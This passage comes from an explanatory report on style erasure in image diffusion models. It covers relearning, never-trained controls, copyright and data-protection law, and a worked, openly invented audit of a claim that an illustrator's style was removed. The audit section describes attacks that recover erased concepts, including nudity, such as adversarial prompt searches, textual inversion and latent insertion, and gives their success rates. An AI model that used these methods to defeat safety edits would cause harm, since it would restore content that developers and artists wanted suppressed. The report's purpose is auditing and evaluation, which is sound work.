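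On new pictures, the adapted photograph model had an average CSD style score of 0.34 across the artists, compared with 0.22 for Stable Diffusion 1.4 prompted with the artist's name. In a user study with 42 raters, 76.2% chose the photograph model's picture as the better match for the artist's style. The photograph model followed the rest of the prompt slightly less well, with a CLIP score of 0.21 against 0.26.

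Neither score reaches the cut-off of 0.5 that Somepalli and colleagues suggested, though Frochte's results give reason to think it too strict.

The comparison also favours the photograph model, which had just trained on the artist's paintings, while Stable Diffusion was given only the artist's name. StyleAligned makes the comparison fairer by giving Stable Diffusion an example too. It makes a new picture share attention features with a reference picture, without any training. Stable Diffusion with StyleAligned scored 0.47, and raters chose the photograph model over it only 31.5% of the time. When Ren and colleagues ran StyleAligned on the photograph model, it scored only 0.22. Training on art evidently helps a model pick up a style from an example.

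One of the artists, the living painter Alan Kenny, gave permission for a LoRA trained on 11 of his works. He thought the results were weak in composition but said, "I see me in them, yes, very strongly".

The experiment doesn't show that the style came entirely from the few paintings. Ren and colleagues estimated which training pictures contributed most to a result. For a picture in Picasso's style, the top five were all his paintings, but for Matisse and Lichtenstein they were photographs. Photographs also contain strong colours, outlines and flat shapes. In *Inventing art styles with no artistic training data*, Abrahamsen and Yao (2023) got painterly pictures from networks trained only on photographs by making the networks use a simulated paintbrush.

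Ren and colleagues also ran a control that the studies of learned words lacked. They tried textual inversion on the photograph model, using the same Van Gogh paintings that had worked for the LoRA, and it failed to produce his style. This supports the view that a learned word has to build on something already in the model. But the evidence is only a set of example pictures, and the model lacked every painter's style, so the result doesn't show what would happen in a model trained on Monet and Munch but not Van Gogh.

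### How many works it takes in ordinary training

A model can learn an artist's style from twenty-two paintings when the training concentrates on them. Ren and colleagues trained for 1,000 steps with five pictures per step, so they used each painting about 230 times. In ordinary training, an artist's works are scattered among billions of other pictures.

Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?*, estimated how many works a model needs under those conditions by comparing different artists within one model. It would be more direct to train one model with no Van Goghs, another with a hundred, and so on, but they estimated that this would cost about $10 million for a single artist, even with an efficient search.

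The researchers chose 400 classical and 400 modern artists whose styles appear in the training data with very different frequencies. For each artist, they searched the captions for the name and used CSD to discard pictures that didn't fit. They then generated 1,000 pictures with the name in the prompt and measured the average CSD similarity between these and the training pictures. Finally, they sorted the artists by frequency and used a change-detection algorithm to find the point where similarity jumped.

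| Model | Classical styles | Modern styles |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.5 | 112 | 198 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 185 | 241 |

Verma and colleagues summarise their results for art and faces as a threshold of 200 to 600 pictures, but three of their four estimates for styles are below 200. Van Gogh, with about 213,000 pictures, is far above all of these estimates. An art expert rated generated pictures for 20 of the styles, and the ratings agreed with the estimated threshold in 95% of cases.

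The method treats artists as interchangeable, using an artist with 100 pictures to estimate how well the model would imitate Van Gogh if it had seen only 100 of his. This is doubtful because some styles are much more distinctive than others. Counting pictures by artist name also misses works. Gustav Adolf Mossa seemed to be an exception because the model imitated him well from only 19 pictures, but Verma and colleagues then found another 15,850 under "Mossa".

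The threshold also concerns the name, so a model might be able to paint in the style of an artist below the threshold without linking that style to the artist's name. The numbers are still useful for building a control. If they are roughly right, a comparison model whose training data still contain a dozen Van Goghs should behave much like one with none, at least when the prompt names him. However, a developer who removes works by searching captions for "Vincent van Gogh" could miss far more than a dozen, as the case of Mossa shows.

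### Two learning curves

If a model that had seen practically no paintings can learn an artist's style from about twenty, then an erased model's ability to do the same is not evidence that it retained the style. The evidence comes from comparing how quickly the two models learn. Let $n_E$ be the number of training steps the erased model needs to reach a chosen style score, and $n_C$ the number the never-trained control needs with the same pictures and settings. A ratio $n_C/n_E$ clearly above 1 suggests that the erased model retained some knowledge of the style.

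A toy model shows how the ratio depends on the choice of control. Describe a network by two numbers: its ability to render the look, $a$, and the link from the name to the look, $b$. The style appears with strength $ab$, and training on the artist's works minimises $\tfrac12(1-ab)^2$. In small steps, gradient descent then changes the two numbers at the rates

$$\frac{db}{dt} = a\,(1-ab), \qquad \frac{da}{dt} = b\,(1-ab).$$

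Every model here starts with $b = 0$ because the name does nothing yet. The link $b$ can then grow only in proportion to the ability $a$, so a model that can already render the look starts relearning the link immediately. The starting values for $a$ are invented.

| Starting model | Ability $a$ | Time until $ab = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| Erased model with only the link cut | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| Control trained on everything but the artist | 0.5 | 1.33 |
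| Control trained on photographs alone | 0.1 | 2.99 |

The erased model learns the style five times as fast as the photograph model, but only a little more than twice as fast as the model that lacks just this artist. The rest of its advantage over the photograph model comes from general skill at painting, which the erased model was supposed to keep. A control like the one in *Opt-In Art* would therefore overstate how much knowledge of the style remains. All three models end up at $ab = 1$, so a tester who checks only after long training will find no difference.

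Nobody appears to have measured this difference for an artist's style. The studies of relearning tested erased models without a control that had never seen the style. Ren and colleagues had something close to such a control, but they compared it with ordinary Stable Diffusion 1.4 rather than an erased model. They trained the same kind of LoRA on both, and raters found the two about equally good at repainting photographs. This compares only the end results, not how fast each model learned. The 100 steps after which ESD-u lost its effect in SDXL also can't be compared with the 1,000 steps that Ren and colleagues used. They trained a different model on different pictures, and 1,000 is when they stopped, which may be long after the style appeared.

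Training a suitable control takes less computing than it used to. Ren and colleagues trained a model the size of Stable Diffusion in about a thirteenth of the original computing time, although on far fewer pictures. A tester could reduce the computing further by fine-tuning a model on the artificial styles of UnlearnCanvas, leaving out one such as "Rust", and comparing how fast that model and an erased one learn it. The base model would have seen rust before, but both models would share that advantage. Pham and colleagues made a similar comparison with handwritten zeros, using a learned word where this test would use training.

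Erasure can also damage a model overall, which slows its relearning and hides residual knowledge. One remedy is to run the same erasure on the control, which has nothing to erase, so that both models start with similar damage. The control would need several training runs to show how much the curves vary by chance. The recipe also has to suit both models, because changing the weight of the content loss alone doubled the style score on the same paintings. These steps don't help if a developer has deliberately made a model slow to retrain. Such a model could relearn a style more slowly than one that never saw it, and the ratio would fall below 1 even though much of the knowledge remained.

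## What counts as success for artists, courts and developers?

Whether it matters that an erased model can relearn a style depends on what the artist wanted from the erasure. An illustrator who loses commissions because people type her name into an image generator may be satisfied once her name no longer produces her style. An illustrator who objects to being trained on without her consent has gained nothing, because the weights were still shaped by her drawings as much as before.

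Bogen and colleagues base their argument on this difference between suppression and removal. They list five mismatches between what people hope to get from unlearning and what the methods do. Most of their examples concern privacy, dangerous chemistry or cartoon characters, but all five mismatches also arise with artists' styles.

### Five mismatches and a mouse

If a law required a developer to remove an illustrator's drawings from a model's training data, editing the model with ESD-x wouldn't comply, however rarely her style appeared afterwards, because suppressing outputs doesn't remove the drawings from the data.

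Removing data doesn't guarantee that the outputs change. Bogen and colleagues give the example of CommonCanvas, an image model trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences, which let others reuse a creator's work. The collection has no unlicensed copyrighted images of Mickey Mouse, but it includes personal photographs that show him, such as snapshots from Disney World. Given the prompt "Mickey Mouse", the model draws a figure that a court could find substantially similar to Disney's.

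The example is a single generated picture, and CommonCanvas's training photographs included Mickey. It therefore shows how hard it is to keep a character out of the training data, not that a model can invent one it was never trained on. A muralist would have the same trouble, because removing every image taken from her website would still leave tourists' photographs of her walls in the data. Anyone building a never-trained control has to decide whether those photographs count as her work, along with students' copies and book covers in the background of other pictures. The control will still learn her style if too many of these images remain, but removing too many also deprives it of street scenes.

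A model also differs from its outputs, which depend partly on the user's prompt. Bogen and colleagues imagine a model retrained without one person's records that still reveals something about that person's health by combining details in the prompt with what it learned from similar people. A painter's style can reappear in the same way if the prompt describes her palette and brushwork well enough.

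The same picture in Greg Rutkowski's style could illustrate a lecture on fantasy art or go on the cover of a game whose publisher would otherwise have hired him, so no edit to the model's weights can allow one use and prevent the other.

The last mismatch is collateral damage, which UCE's lost objects in UnlearnCanvas and the worry about Munch's skies have already illustrated.

Bogen and colleagues also point out a conflict within suppression. A filter that blocks pictures of Spiderman has to recognise him, probably because its developer trained it on pictures of him. A filter for an illustrator's style would need her drawings for the same reason. If she wants to prevent both imitation of her style and use of her work, she may have to allow some use of her work to prevent the imitation.

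### What an artist might be asking for

An artist who wants a model to stop producing imitations of her work on demand is asking for suppression. She cares mainly about how often ordinary users get her style, and less about residual knowledge that takes a hundred steps of further training to bring out. A model retrained without her work might even serve her worse than an edited one, if it could assemble her style from similar artists' work.

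For an artist who objects to the use of their works, only removal is enough, which in practice means training a new model. Bogen and colleagues make a similar argument about personal data. If people object that nobody asked for their consent, suppression may not address the complaint, and what the model can still infer from other people's data may not matter, provided those people agreed to its use. Similarly, an imitation based only on what a model learned from consenting artists would be unwelcome but would not violate the artist's refusal.

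Some artists may mainly want a developer to acknowledge that they said no. Alan Kenny let researchers train a LoRA on eleven of his works, which shows that an artist can accept imitation when somebody asks first. Editing one model does little to acknowledge a refusal, because the developer may train the next version on the same pictures. A lasting acknowledgement would be a list of refusals that the developer checks before each training run, when leaving pictures out takes the least work.

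One of the three wishes can be granted without the other two. If Emad Mostaque's account of Stable Diffusion 2.0 is right, Rutkowski got fewer imitations by accident, while his paintings were still in the training data and nobody had acknowledged any objection.

### Copyright protects the painting

In the United States, copyright covers "original works of authorship fixed in any tangible medium of expression". Bogen and colleagues explain that this protects a particular image but not the ideas in it. A general manner of painting, such as thick strokes and strong yellows, counts mostly as an idea, so a new picture of a harbour in an illustrator's manner doesn't normally infringe her copyright. She also can't easily argue that everything the model produces derives from her work, because the courts had so far rejected the claim that all outputs of a generative model are derivative works.

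Style and protected expression are hard to separate. Courts ask whether two works are substantially similar in their expression, and they have no formula for deciding this. Taking a colour scheme may be a problem with one work and harmless with another. An imitation that copies the palette, pose and layout of a particular painting could well infringe. A low CSD score wouldn't rule that out, because CSD measures similarity to an artist's style, not to the individual work that a copyright claim concerns.

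(Van Gogh died in 1890 and his copyright expired long ago, so the field's favourite test case raises none of these questions.)

Recognisable characters give artists and studios a firmer basis for a claim. Axel Scheffler, who illustrated *The Gruffalo*, has threatened AI firms with legal action over generated images of the monster and has proposed to sue in Germany, according to Legal 500's *The Gruffalo Goes To Court* (2026). Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. are suing the image service Midjourney. Clough (2026) reports in *Midjourney Fights Uphill To Trim Studios' AI Infringement Suit* that a California judge signalled on 23 November 2026 that he was inclined to let the studios argue that Midjourney encouraged its users to infringe. A style erasure that stopped a model responding to Scheffler's name would achieve little for him if the prompt "the Gruffalo" still produced the monster.

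Style may matter more to the other half of the American dispute, whether developers were allowed to copy the works for training. Developers rely on fair use, a defence that depends partly on harm to the market for the original. Legal 500's *AI Training And Fair Use After The First Appellate Ruling* (2026) describes two kinds of harm that judges have considered. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, a case about books, Judge Chhabria found fair use on the record before him but warned that "market dilution" from a model's outputs could defeat the defence in a better-developed case. In *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS*, the Third Circuit counted harm to a potential market for licensing training data. The court expressly distinguished disputes over generative AI, so its reasoning may not apply to image models.

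Suppressing an illustrator's style reduces the harm from generated pictures that compete with her own, and a developer could cite the erasure in defence of the training. It does nothing about the licence fee she never received, which calls for a different remedy. This is speculation about how a future court might reason, but it suggests that a style could affect a copyright case without being protected itself.

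Either side in a lawsuit could also use the never-trained control as evidence. If a company retrained its model without the plaintiff's paintings and the new model still produced a close match, the company might argue that the paintings hadn't caused the match, since independent creation is a defence to infringement. Bogen and colleagues call this argument tempting but incorrect, because copies and derivative works may remain in the training data. They also object to the reverse argument, that a different result shows the paintings caused the original match. The difference may be due to chance, because two training runs on identical data can produce different pictures. Comparing several runs would account for chance, but it would be expensive and wouldn't rule out hidden copies.

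### Are the weights a copy?

A model that contained a copy of a painting could infringe copyright without generating anything. Two European courts gave opposite answers on whether a model can infringe in this way, within a week of each other.

The photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI in England over Stable Diffusion. It dropped its claim about the training during the trial because it had no evidence that the training took place in the United Kingdom. Its remaining copyright claim was that Stability AI had imported an "infringing copy", meaning the model itself. On 4 November 2025 Mrs Justice Joanna Smith ruled that something intangible, such as software, could be an infringing copy, but that Stable Diffusion was not one because it doesn't store the works. The European Audiovisual Observatory quotes her as saying that the model's weights "are purely the product of the patterns and features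 which they have learnt".

On 11 November the Regional Court of Munich I ruled for GEMA, which collects royalties for music authors, against OpenAI over the lyrics of nine German songs. Mondaq's *The Historic Ruling Of The Regional Court In Munich* summarises the reasoning. When asked simple questions, such as what the lyrics of a named song were, ChatGPT returned large parts of the text almost unchanged. The court concluded that the model's parameters contained the lyrics, and that storing a text as probability values still copies it. GEMA didn't have to identify where in the model the lyrics were.

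The rulings conflict less than the headlines suggested. According to Faegre Drinker (2025), a law firm, Getty argued that making Stable Diffusion would have infringed copyright if Stability AI had done it in the UK, not that the model was a copy of its photographs or contained any. Barry Sookman's *Copyright infringement and AI* (2025) adds that the judge relied on an unchallenged report by an expert witness, Professor Brox, explaining why training doesn't store the data. That claim is too broad as a general statement about Stable Diffusion, because researchers have extracted near-copies of some training images. An English court might decide differently if a claimant presented one of those images and argued that the weights contained it.

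On 31 July 2026 the Munich court went further, largely upholding GEMA's claims against Suno, a music generator, over six songs. DATEV's *Urteil GEMA gegen SUNO* explains that GEMA had entered the original lyrics, a musical style and the title, but nothing about melody, harmony, rhythm or arrangement. Suno argued that the outputs resembled the songs because of the prompts and general patterns its model had learned.

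GEMA's test was well designed because the prompts contained no melody and so can't have supplied one directly, although a title may identify a song that the model has learned. Latent inversion would be much weaker evidence in court, because the starting noise can already contain the picture.

A style is not a copy under either court's reasoning. The Munich rulings concern songs that listeners or readers can recognise, so the equivalent in art is a memorised painting. The brushwork a model learns from hundreds of an illustrator's drawings is much closer to the "patterns and features" in the English judgment.

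For a memorised painting, though, what a developer has to do depends on the legal theory. If the weights contain a copy, blocking the title doesn't remove it. The developer would have to edit the weights until the model no longer produced the painting, and a court would then have to decide whether a painting that appears only after an elaborate attack still counts as a copy. Bogen and colleagues expect that such circumstances could matter. Getty's theory is stricter. If a model infringes because of how it was made, editing it after training presumably wouldn't be enough, and the developer would need a model made differently.

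Getty is still pressing that theory. It received permission to appeal in December 2025 from a judge who saw "potentially far-reaching ramifications for AI models" (Tobitt, 2025, *Getty vs Stability AI ruling is ‘damp squib’*). The Court of Appeal was due to hear the case in November 2026 (Pinsent Masons, *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*), and on 23 November the Legal 500 article on the Gruffalo still referred to the appeal as current. Getty also has a separate case against Stability AI in California. OpenAI has appealed against the first Munich ruling, which it says rests on a misunderstanding of how models work (Deutschlandfunk, 2026, *ChatGPT-Firma geht gegen Urteil zu Nutzung von Liedtexten*). Developers therefore can't yet treat either answer as settled law.

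### The right to erasure

Data-protection law offers a different route by giving people the right to have information about them deleted. The best-known version is Article 17 of the GDPR, the European Union's data-protection regulation. Machine unlearning researchers often assume that Article 17 covers trained models as well as datasets, but Bogen and colleagues say this is still very much under debate.

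The right to erasure covers personal data, which a drawing style alone probably isn't. A caption that pairs a living illustrator's name with her drawings might qualify, and so might a model's ability to respond to her name. If so, the personal part of what the model learned is the link from her name to her style, which UCE and ESD-x cut.

A 2019 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice partly supports that kind of remedy. The court held that Google had to stop showing certain results to people in the EU who searched for a person's name, using measures that prevented access to those results or would "at the very least, seriously discourage" it. Google didn't necessarily have to delete the information from its storage. The comparison is limited, though, because a search engine points to pages that other people publish, while an image developer has copied the drawings itself.

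Where the law does require deletion of the training data, the deadline is also a problem, because some laws allow only weeks. Gandikota and colleagues put the training of Stable Diffusion 2.0 at 150,000 GPU-hours, which would take 24 days on 256 graphics cards, so a company could barely retrain once before the deadline. It couldn't retrain for every request, but it could collect requests and retrain for many people together. Some laws make exceptions when deletion would take disproportionate effort. California's regulators treat inferences about a consumer as personal information when a business uses them to build a profile, which an image generator doesn't usually do.

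### A service and a download

A company that runs a model on its own servers can combine several kinds of suppression. It can refuse prompts, edit the weights and check finished pictures. If someone discovers that an artist's nickname still produces the style, the company can block that nickname the same day.

In the Getty case, suppression was enough to end part of the dispute, at least by Getty's account. Getty had also complained about pictures that Stable Diffusion generated, and it says it dropped this claim because Stability AI agreed to block the prompts in question. Mondaq's *Getty Images vs. Stability AI* notes that the exact agreement isn't public, and doubts that blocking a limited number of prompts was much of a victory. That doubt seems fair, since blocking exact prompts leaves every other wording available.

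Bogen and colleagues note that a downloadable model can't carry system-level safeguards with it, so everyone who builds a product on it has to add their own. The only suppression included in the download is an edit to the weights. This makes style erasure more useful for downloadable models but also easier to undo, because a user with about twenty of the artist's works can train a LoRA to restore the style. The company also can't recall earlier versions, so anyone who saved Stable Diffusion 1.4 in 2022 still has a model that responds to Rutkowski's name.

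The law may also treat the two forms of release differently. Law360's *Getty Gets Pyrrhic Victory In UK Stability AI Case* reports that the judge regarded offering the weights to British users for download as importing the model, but didn't extend this view to versions that people used online through Stability AI's DreamStudio. If Getty wins its appeal, a company that releases weights could face a claim that a company with a foreign server might avoid. The company that releases weights also has less control over what users do.

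It is easier to say who should act when the model runs as a hosted service. According to Mondaq's *AI Training Meets Copyright Law*, the Munich court held OpenAI responsible for infringing lyrics, rather than the users who asked for them, because OpenAI designs and trains the models. Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion* reports that an adviser to the EU's highest court has suggested Google could be liable for answers from its Gemini chatbot that infringe copyright. Neither case involves a model that someone else downloaded and retrained. It would be odd to hold the original developer responsible for a style that someone else restored with a LoRA, but less odd if restoring it took only one line of code.

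Bogen and colleagues think courts and regulators should ask for reasonable best efforts. A company might have to remove specific works from the training data and suppress related outputs, but it wouldn't face massive fines if the model still produced something similar. A company that hosts its model could continue these efforts for as long as the service runs, while one that releases downloadable weights has to make nearly all of them before the release. It therefore seems reasonable to expect more testing at that point.

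### Worth doing, but is it unlearning?

The best argument for suppression is that most imitation plausibly starts with someone typing the artist's name. In tests by Wei and colleagues, a painter's name worked far more often than a short description, and ESD disabled the name almost completely. The complaints about Rutkowski's name in Stable Diffusion 2.0 also suggest that users had no other prompt that worked as well. However, complaints don't establish how much imitation relies on names.

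A determined imitator can train a LoRA on an artist's images, even for a model that was never trained on the artist's work. If erasure has to stop that person, retraining from scratch without the artist's work fails too. It seems unreasonable to withhold a remedy that takes seconds and prevents most casual imitation just because, like every other remedy, it can't stop a determined imitator.

People who object to calling this unlearning accept all of that, but they worry about what others will do if they believe the word. An artist who hears that a model has unlearned her work may withdraw a complaint about the training. A judge may accept an edit instead of ordering the model destroyed, a remedy American copyright law allows for infringing material. A company that builds a product on the edited weights may skip its own safeguards. Each would be relying on a removal that didn't happen, and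 an artist is unlikely to have the means to check. The worry isn't far-fetched, because ESD was claimed to remove concepts "permanently" and tests using textual inversion contradicted that within months.

Bogen and colleagues accept that "unlearning" now covers suppression too, though they add that suppression methods arguably have nothing to do with unlearning and look more like alignment, which here means further training to make a model behave as its developer wants. The wider usage does little harm among specialists who know what a benchmark measures, but an artist can't tell from the word whether a company has removed the style from the model or only suppressed it. "Suppression" would be the clearer word when that is what the company has done.

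So the two positions are compatible. A company could suppress a style and tell the artist that typing her name no longer produces it, that her drawings were in the training data, and that the model still contains what it learned from them. The company's lawyers may well object to the last two statements, because a company defending against a copyright claim has little reason to volunteer them.

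## How would one audit a claim that a style has been removed?

A company that tells an illustrator it has removed her style could mean any of four things. The table lists them from weakest to strongest.

| Claim | Test | Access needed | Result that refutes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her name no longer works | Prompts that name her, each with several starting noises | An ordinary user account | Her style appears clearly more often than in a never-trained control's pictures |
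| Readable rewordings don't work | Nicknames, titles, places, descriptions | An ordinary user account | The same, for any kind of rewording |
| No input found by search works | Adversarial prompts, learned words or chosen starting noises, up to a fixed budget | The weights | The search succeeds clearly more often than on the control |
| The model behaves and relearns like a never-trained control | All of the above, plus further training on her works | The weights and a control | A gap in any test, or faster relearning |

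All four claims are relative to the control. An artist who only wants fewer imitations may prefer absolute rates, because a resemblance hurts her whatever its cause.

On a hosted service, the first two tests measure the whole service, including any prompt filter, so passing them reveals little about the weights. The third claim must also specify the kind of input. *No Concept Escapes the Audit* (2026) tested erasure methods built to resist adversarial prompts and recovered the erased concepts by inserting, partway through denoising, a latent that carries information about the concept. Like other results from chosen latents, this is weak evidence about what the model kept, but it shows that resistance to one kind of search doesn't carry over to another.

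### Fixing the plan

Suppose Tilda Marrow draws night markets in coloured ink, and a company claims to have removed her style from a model the size of Stable Diffusion 1.4. Marrow and all the numbers in her audit are invented, but the formulas and the results from named papers are real.

Before receiving the weights, the auditor writes two sets of 50 prompts. The company sees them only after it hands over the finished weights, so it can't tailor the erasure to them. The first set names Marrow in varied sentences. In the second, ten prompts use nicknames or misspellings, ten are in other languages, ten combine titles of her works with a new subject, ten use places and motifs, and ten describe her linework. The auditor runs each prompt with the same ten seeds (numbers that determine the starting noise) on the original model, the erased model and the control, so each set gives 500 pictures per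 model.

The plan also fixes the style classifier and its cut-off, the sampler and guidance strength, the neighbouring styles, and the recipe for retraining. It sets a margin of ten percentage points for the gap between the erased model and the control. A claim fails if the 95% interval for that gap lies entirely above zero, and the audit supports it only if the interval lies entirely below ten. Any other result is inconclusive. Without this rule, a company could run a tiny audit, find no significant difference and call that a pass.

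The search budget matters at least as much. In *Certifying Concept Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Mansi, Marzari and Leofante (2026) ran automated prompt searches against models from which ESD or UCE had erased sexual content. With 100 queries, the success rate was 0% on both models. With 10,000, it was 8% on ESD and 65% on UCE, and still rising. A failed search therefore means very little unless the number of queries is reported.

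### Why one seed per prompt misleads

Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues (2026), in *Weeding Out Bad Seeds*, erased nudity with nine methods and ran 200 prompts on each model, first with one fixed seed and then with 20 seeds. For ESD, the failure rate was 14.0% with the single seed and 12.75% with the 20, so one seed was good enough for estimating the average but much worse for identifying safe prompts. Among prompts that had passed with the fixed seed, nudity returned in 7% of the new pictures for ESD and 25% for UCE. The paper's headline figure of 55% comes from Forget-Me-Not, which had already clearly failed the single-seed test, with nudity in about three quarters of the pictures.

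If a prompt brings the style back in 30% of images, a test with one seed has a 70% chance of missing the style, but a test with ten seeds has only a 3% chance.

Ten pictures from one prompt also tell the auditor less than ten pictures from different prompts, because they tend to succeed or fail together. If $n$ is the number of pictures, $m$ the number per prompt and $\rho$ the correlation between pictures from the same prompt, the effective sample is

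$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}.$$

The figures from Komaei Koma and colleagues allow a rough estimate of $\rho$. If the overall failure rate is $p$, a picture whose neighbour from the same prompt passed should fail at a rate of $p(1-\rho)$. For UCE, the overall rate was 33.5% and the rate among pictures whose neighbour passed was 25%, so $\rho$ is about 0.25. Across the nine methods, the estimates run from about 0.1 to 0.7. These estimates are for nudity, and styles may differ, so the auditor should estimate the correlation in a pilot. If Marrow's pilot gives 0.3, her 500 pictures per model are equivalent to about 135 independent ones.

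More seeds would hardly help. At a correlation of 0.3, 50 prompts can never give more evidence than 50/0.3, or about 167, independent pictures, however many seeds are used. Doubling the number of prompts doubles the effective sample. *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* (2026) judges the erasure of each object on 200 pictures from a single prompt, "a photo of" the object. At the same correlation, those 200 pictures give about as much evidence about prompts in general as three independent ones.

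### The name

In Marrow's audit, the classifier flags her style in 390 of the original model's 500 pictures from the first set, two of the control's and none of the erased model's. The upper limit on the erased model's rate, by the rule of three, is about $3/n_{\text{eff}}$, or 2.2%. Treating the pictures as independent would have given 0.6%.

This puts an upper limit on how often the classifier flags a picture, but the style may appear more often than that if the classifier misses some. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes an extreme case from a chatbot that takes food orders. Its automatic check flagged none of 100 conversations, but human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects in them. No formula can recover the true rate from a result of zero flags like this one.

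So raters need to look at some of the unflagged pictures, and the auditor needs to test the classifier on weakened versions of Marrow's style, made by applying the edit at half strength. If the classifier catches 75% of those, the limit rises from 2.2% to about 3%, which is well inside the margin, so the first claim holds.

### The rewordings

On the second set, the classifier flags 130 of the erased model's pictures. Some are mistakes, and it has missed others. Let $s$ be its sensitivity, the share of pictures in Marrow's style that it flags, and $f$ its false positive rate, the share of other pictures that it flags. If the true rate is $\theta$, the observed rate should be $\theta s + (1-\theta) f$. Solving for $\theta$ gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which epidemiologists have used since 1978:

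$$\text{true rate} = \frac{\text{observed rate} - f}{s - f}$$

As *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes, this assumes a classifier that does better than guessing, with $s$ greater than $f$. To estimate the two rates, raters label 200 randomly chosen pictures from each model. The results, all invented, are:

| Model | Flagged | Sensitivity | False positive rate | Corrected rate |
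|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 260 of 500 (52.0%) | 90% | 5% | 55% |
| Erased | 130 of 500 (26.0%) | 75% | 5% | 30% |
| Control | 53 of 500 (10.6%) | 75% | 5% | 8% |

Labelling each model separately is worth the work. Using the original model's error rates for all three would shrink the gap between the erased model and the control from 22 points to 18. Sharing error rates can distort a comparison much more than this. In one case in Fiedler's *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), the corrected result confidently favoured the worse of two language models.

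The 22-point estimate is uncertain. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula that includes the variance from both the test pictures and the labelled ones. With the effective sample size in place of the number of pictures, the formula gives an interval of roughly 7 to 37 points. The whole interval is above zero, so the second claim fails.

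An auditor who doesn't want to assume a correlation can instead use a cluster bootstrap, which means drawing 50 prompts at random with replacement, keeping all ten pictures for each, redoing the correction, and repeating the process a few thousand times. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) did this with scientific papers in place of prompts, and set negative corrected rates to zero. When measuring the gap between two models, it is better to subtract the corrected rates without first setting negative ones to zero, since changing only one of the rates would distort the difference.

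The failures are also concentrated in the ten prompts with titles, which produced 71 of the erased model's 130 flagged pictures, compared with 6 of the control's 53. The company evidently redirected her name but not her titles.

An audit of this size can refute a claim much more easily than support one. Even if the two models had flagged equal numbers, the interval would still have extended above ten points. Narrowing the interval to a third of its width takes about nine times as many prompts and labels.

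### The search and the retraining

The two stronger claims include the second, so they fail too. The auditor keeps testing to find out how much of the style the model kept.

The plan allows ten textual inversion searches per model, each with the same six drawings and 3,000 steps. The auditor tests every learned word on scenes and seeds that the search didn't use, because a search can find a word that only suits its own seeds. The style appears in 62% of the erased model's pictures and 35% of the control's. If the company promised that no search would succeed, the erased model's 62% rate is enough to disprove the claim. Only the 27-point gap between the two models is evidence that the erased model still has knowledge of the style.

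Mansi and colleagues offer an alternative to searching. They take the embedding of a prompt that names the concept, move it by limited amounts in directions associated with the concept, and calculate an upper bound on how often the concept appears in that neighbourhood. For a margin of $\epsilon$ and a failure probability of $\delta$, the number of pictures is

$$N = \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2\epsilon^2},$$

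or about 12,270 for a margin of 1.5 points with $\delta = 0.004$. The bound is cautious about the classifiers, because it adds their error rates instead of correcting for them. For violence in an unedited model it came to 73.7%, of which 27 points were classifier error.

But the bound doesn't cover inputs outside the neighbourhood. After MACE had erased ten UnlearnCanvas styles one at a time, the bound averaged 42.7%, while an existing attack succeeded 50.2% of the time. The formula also assumes independent samples, but Mansi and colleagues generated their pictures from only 600 prompts per concept. If pictures from the same prompt had a correlation of 0.3, the 12,270 pictures would count as only about 1,800 independent samples, and the margin would grow to about four points.

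For the relearning test, the auditor trains the same LoRA on 20 of Marrow's drawings in the erased model and in the control, after running the company's edit on a copy of the control so that both start with similar damage. Each model gets five training runs. These are the average corrected rates, again invented:

| Training steps | Erased model | Control |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 50 | 48% | 19% |
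| 100 | 71% | 44% |
| 200 | 80% | 70% |
| 400 | 82% | 81% |

The plan was to compare the models at the 50% level. The erased model reaches it after about 54 steps and the control after about 123, or 2.3 times as many. If the slowest run on the erased model takes 70 steps and the fastest on the control takes 95, chance variation between runs is unlikely to explain the difference. After 400 steps, the models no longer differ.

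### The neighbours

Marrow and the auditor chose five neighbouring styles in advance. For the closest style, the classifier identifies the right artist in 74% of the original model's pictures, 70% of the control's and 51% of the erased model's. The control was trained without Marrow's drawings, which accounts for four points of the drop, so the other 19 are damage from the edit. Accuracy for each of the other four styles falls by two points. The average drop across all five is about six points, which would have looked harmless.

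The auditor also cannot rely on a method's benchmark average, because results vary by style. When Komaei Koma and colleagues tested ESD on ten UnlearnCanvas styles, the model still drew the other styles correctly in 87.7% of pictures after Expressionism was removed, but in only 66.6% after Monet was removed. Their style results need checking, though, because adding their own technique to ESD raised this score by exactly 2.51 points for nine of the ten styles, which is unlikely if each was measured separately.

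### When there is no control

Marrow's auditor was lucky to have a control, because few companies would use the compute needed to train one for a single complaint. CommonCanvas, a model of similar design, took 73,800 GPU-hours to train, according to Ren and colleagues.

The best substitute that doesn't require a second model is probably a group of artists whose work can't be in the training data, for example because they first published after the company collected it. The auditor picks ten whose work is about as distinctive as Marrow's and runs the same searches and retraining for each of them on the erased model. If their styles take between 90 and 160 steps to learn and hers takes 54, her result falls well outside their range. General damage from the edit affects all eleven artists. The comparison assumes that her style is no easier to learn than theirs, so one or two comparison artists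 aren't enough.

A company can also test its method on a style it has added itself. It saves a copy of the model, trains the original on a new artist's style with that artist's permission, erases the style, and compares the result with the copy, which serves as a control because it was never trained on that style. However, a style learned in a few hundred steps at the end of training may be easier to erase than one learned alongside everything else.

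Ren and colleagues' photograph model is a poor stand-in for a model trained without Marrow's work, because it is missing far more than one artist's images. They estimate that over 191 million images, or 32.9% of a collection used to train Stable Diffusion 1.4, contain artwork. Still, if the erased model learns Marrow's style no faster than the photograph model does, that is some evidence in the company's favour, provided that the edit hasn't damaged the erased model or made it hard to retrain.

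If none of these is possible, the auditor can still report how often her name, the rewordings and the searches produce her style, but cannot tell how much of the result is due to residual knowledge.
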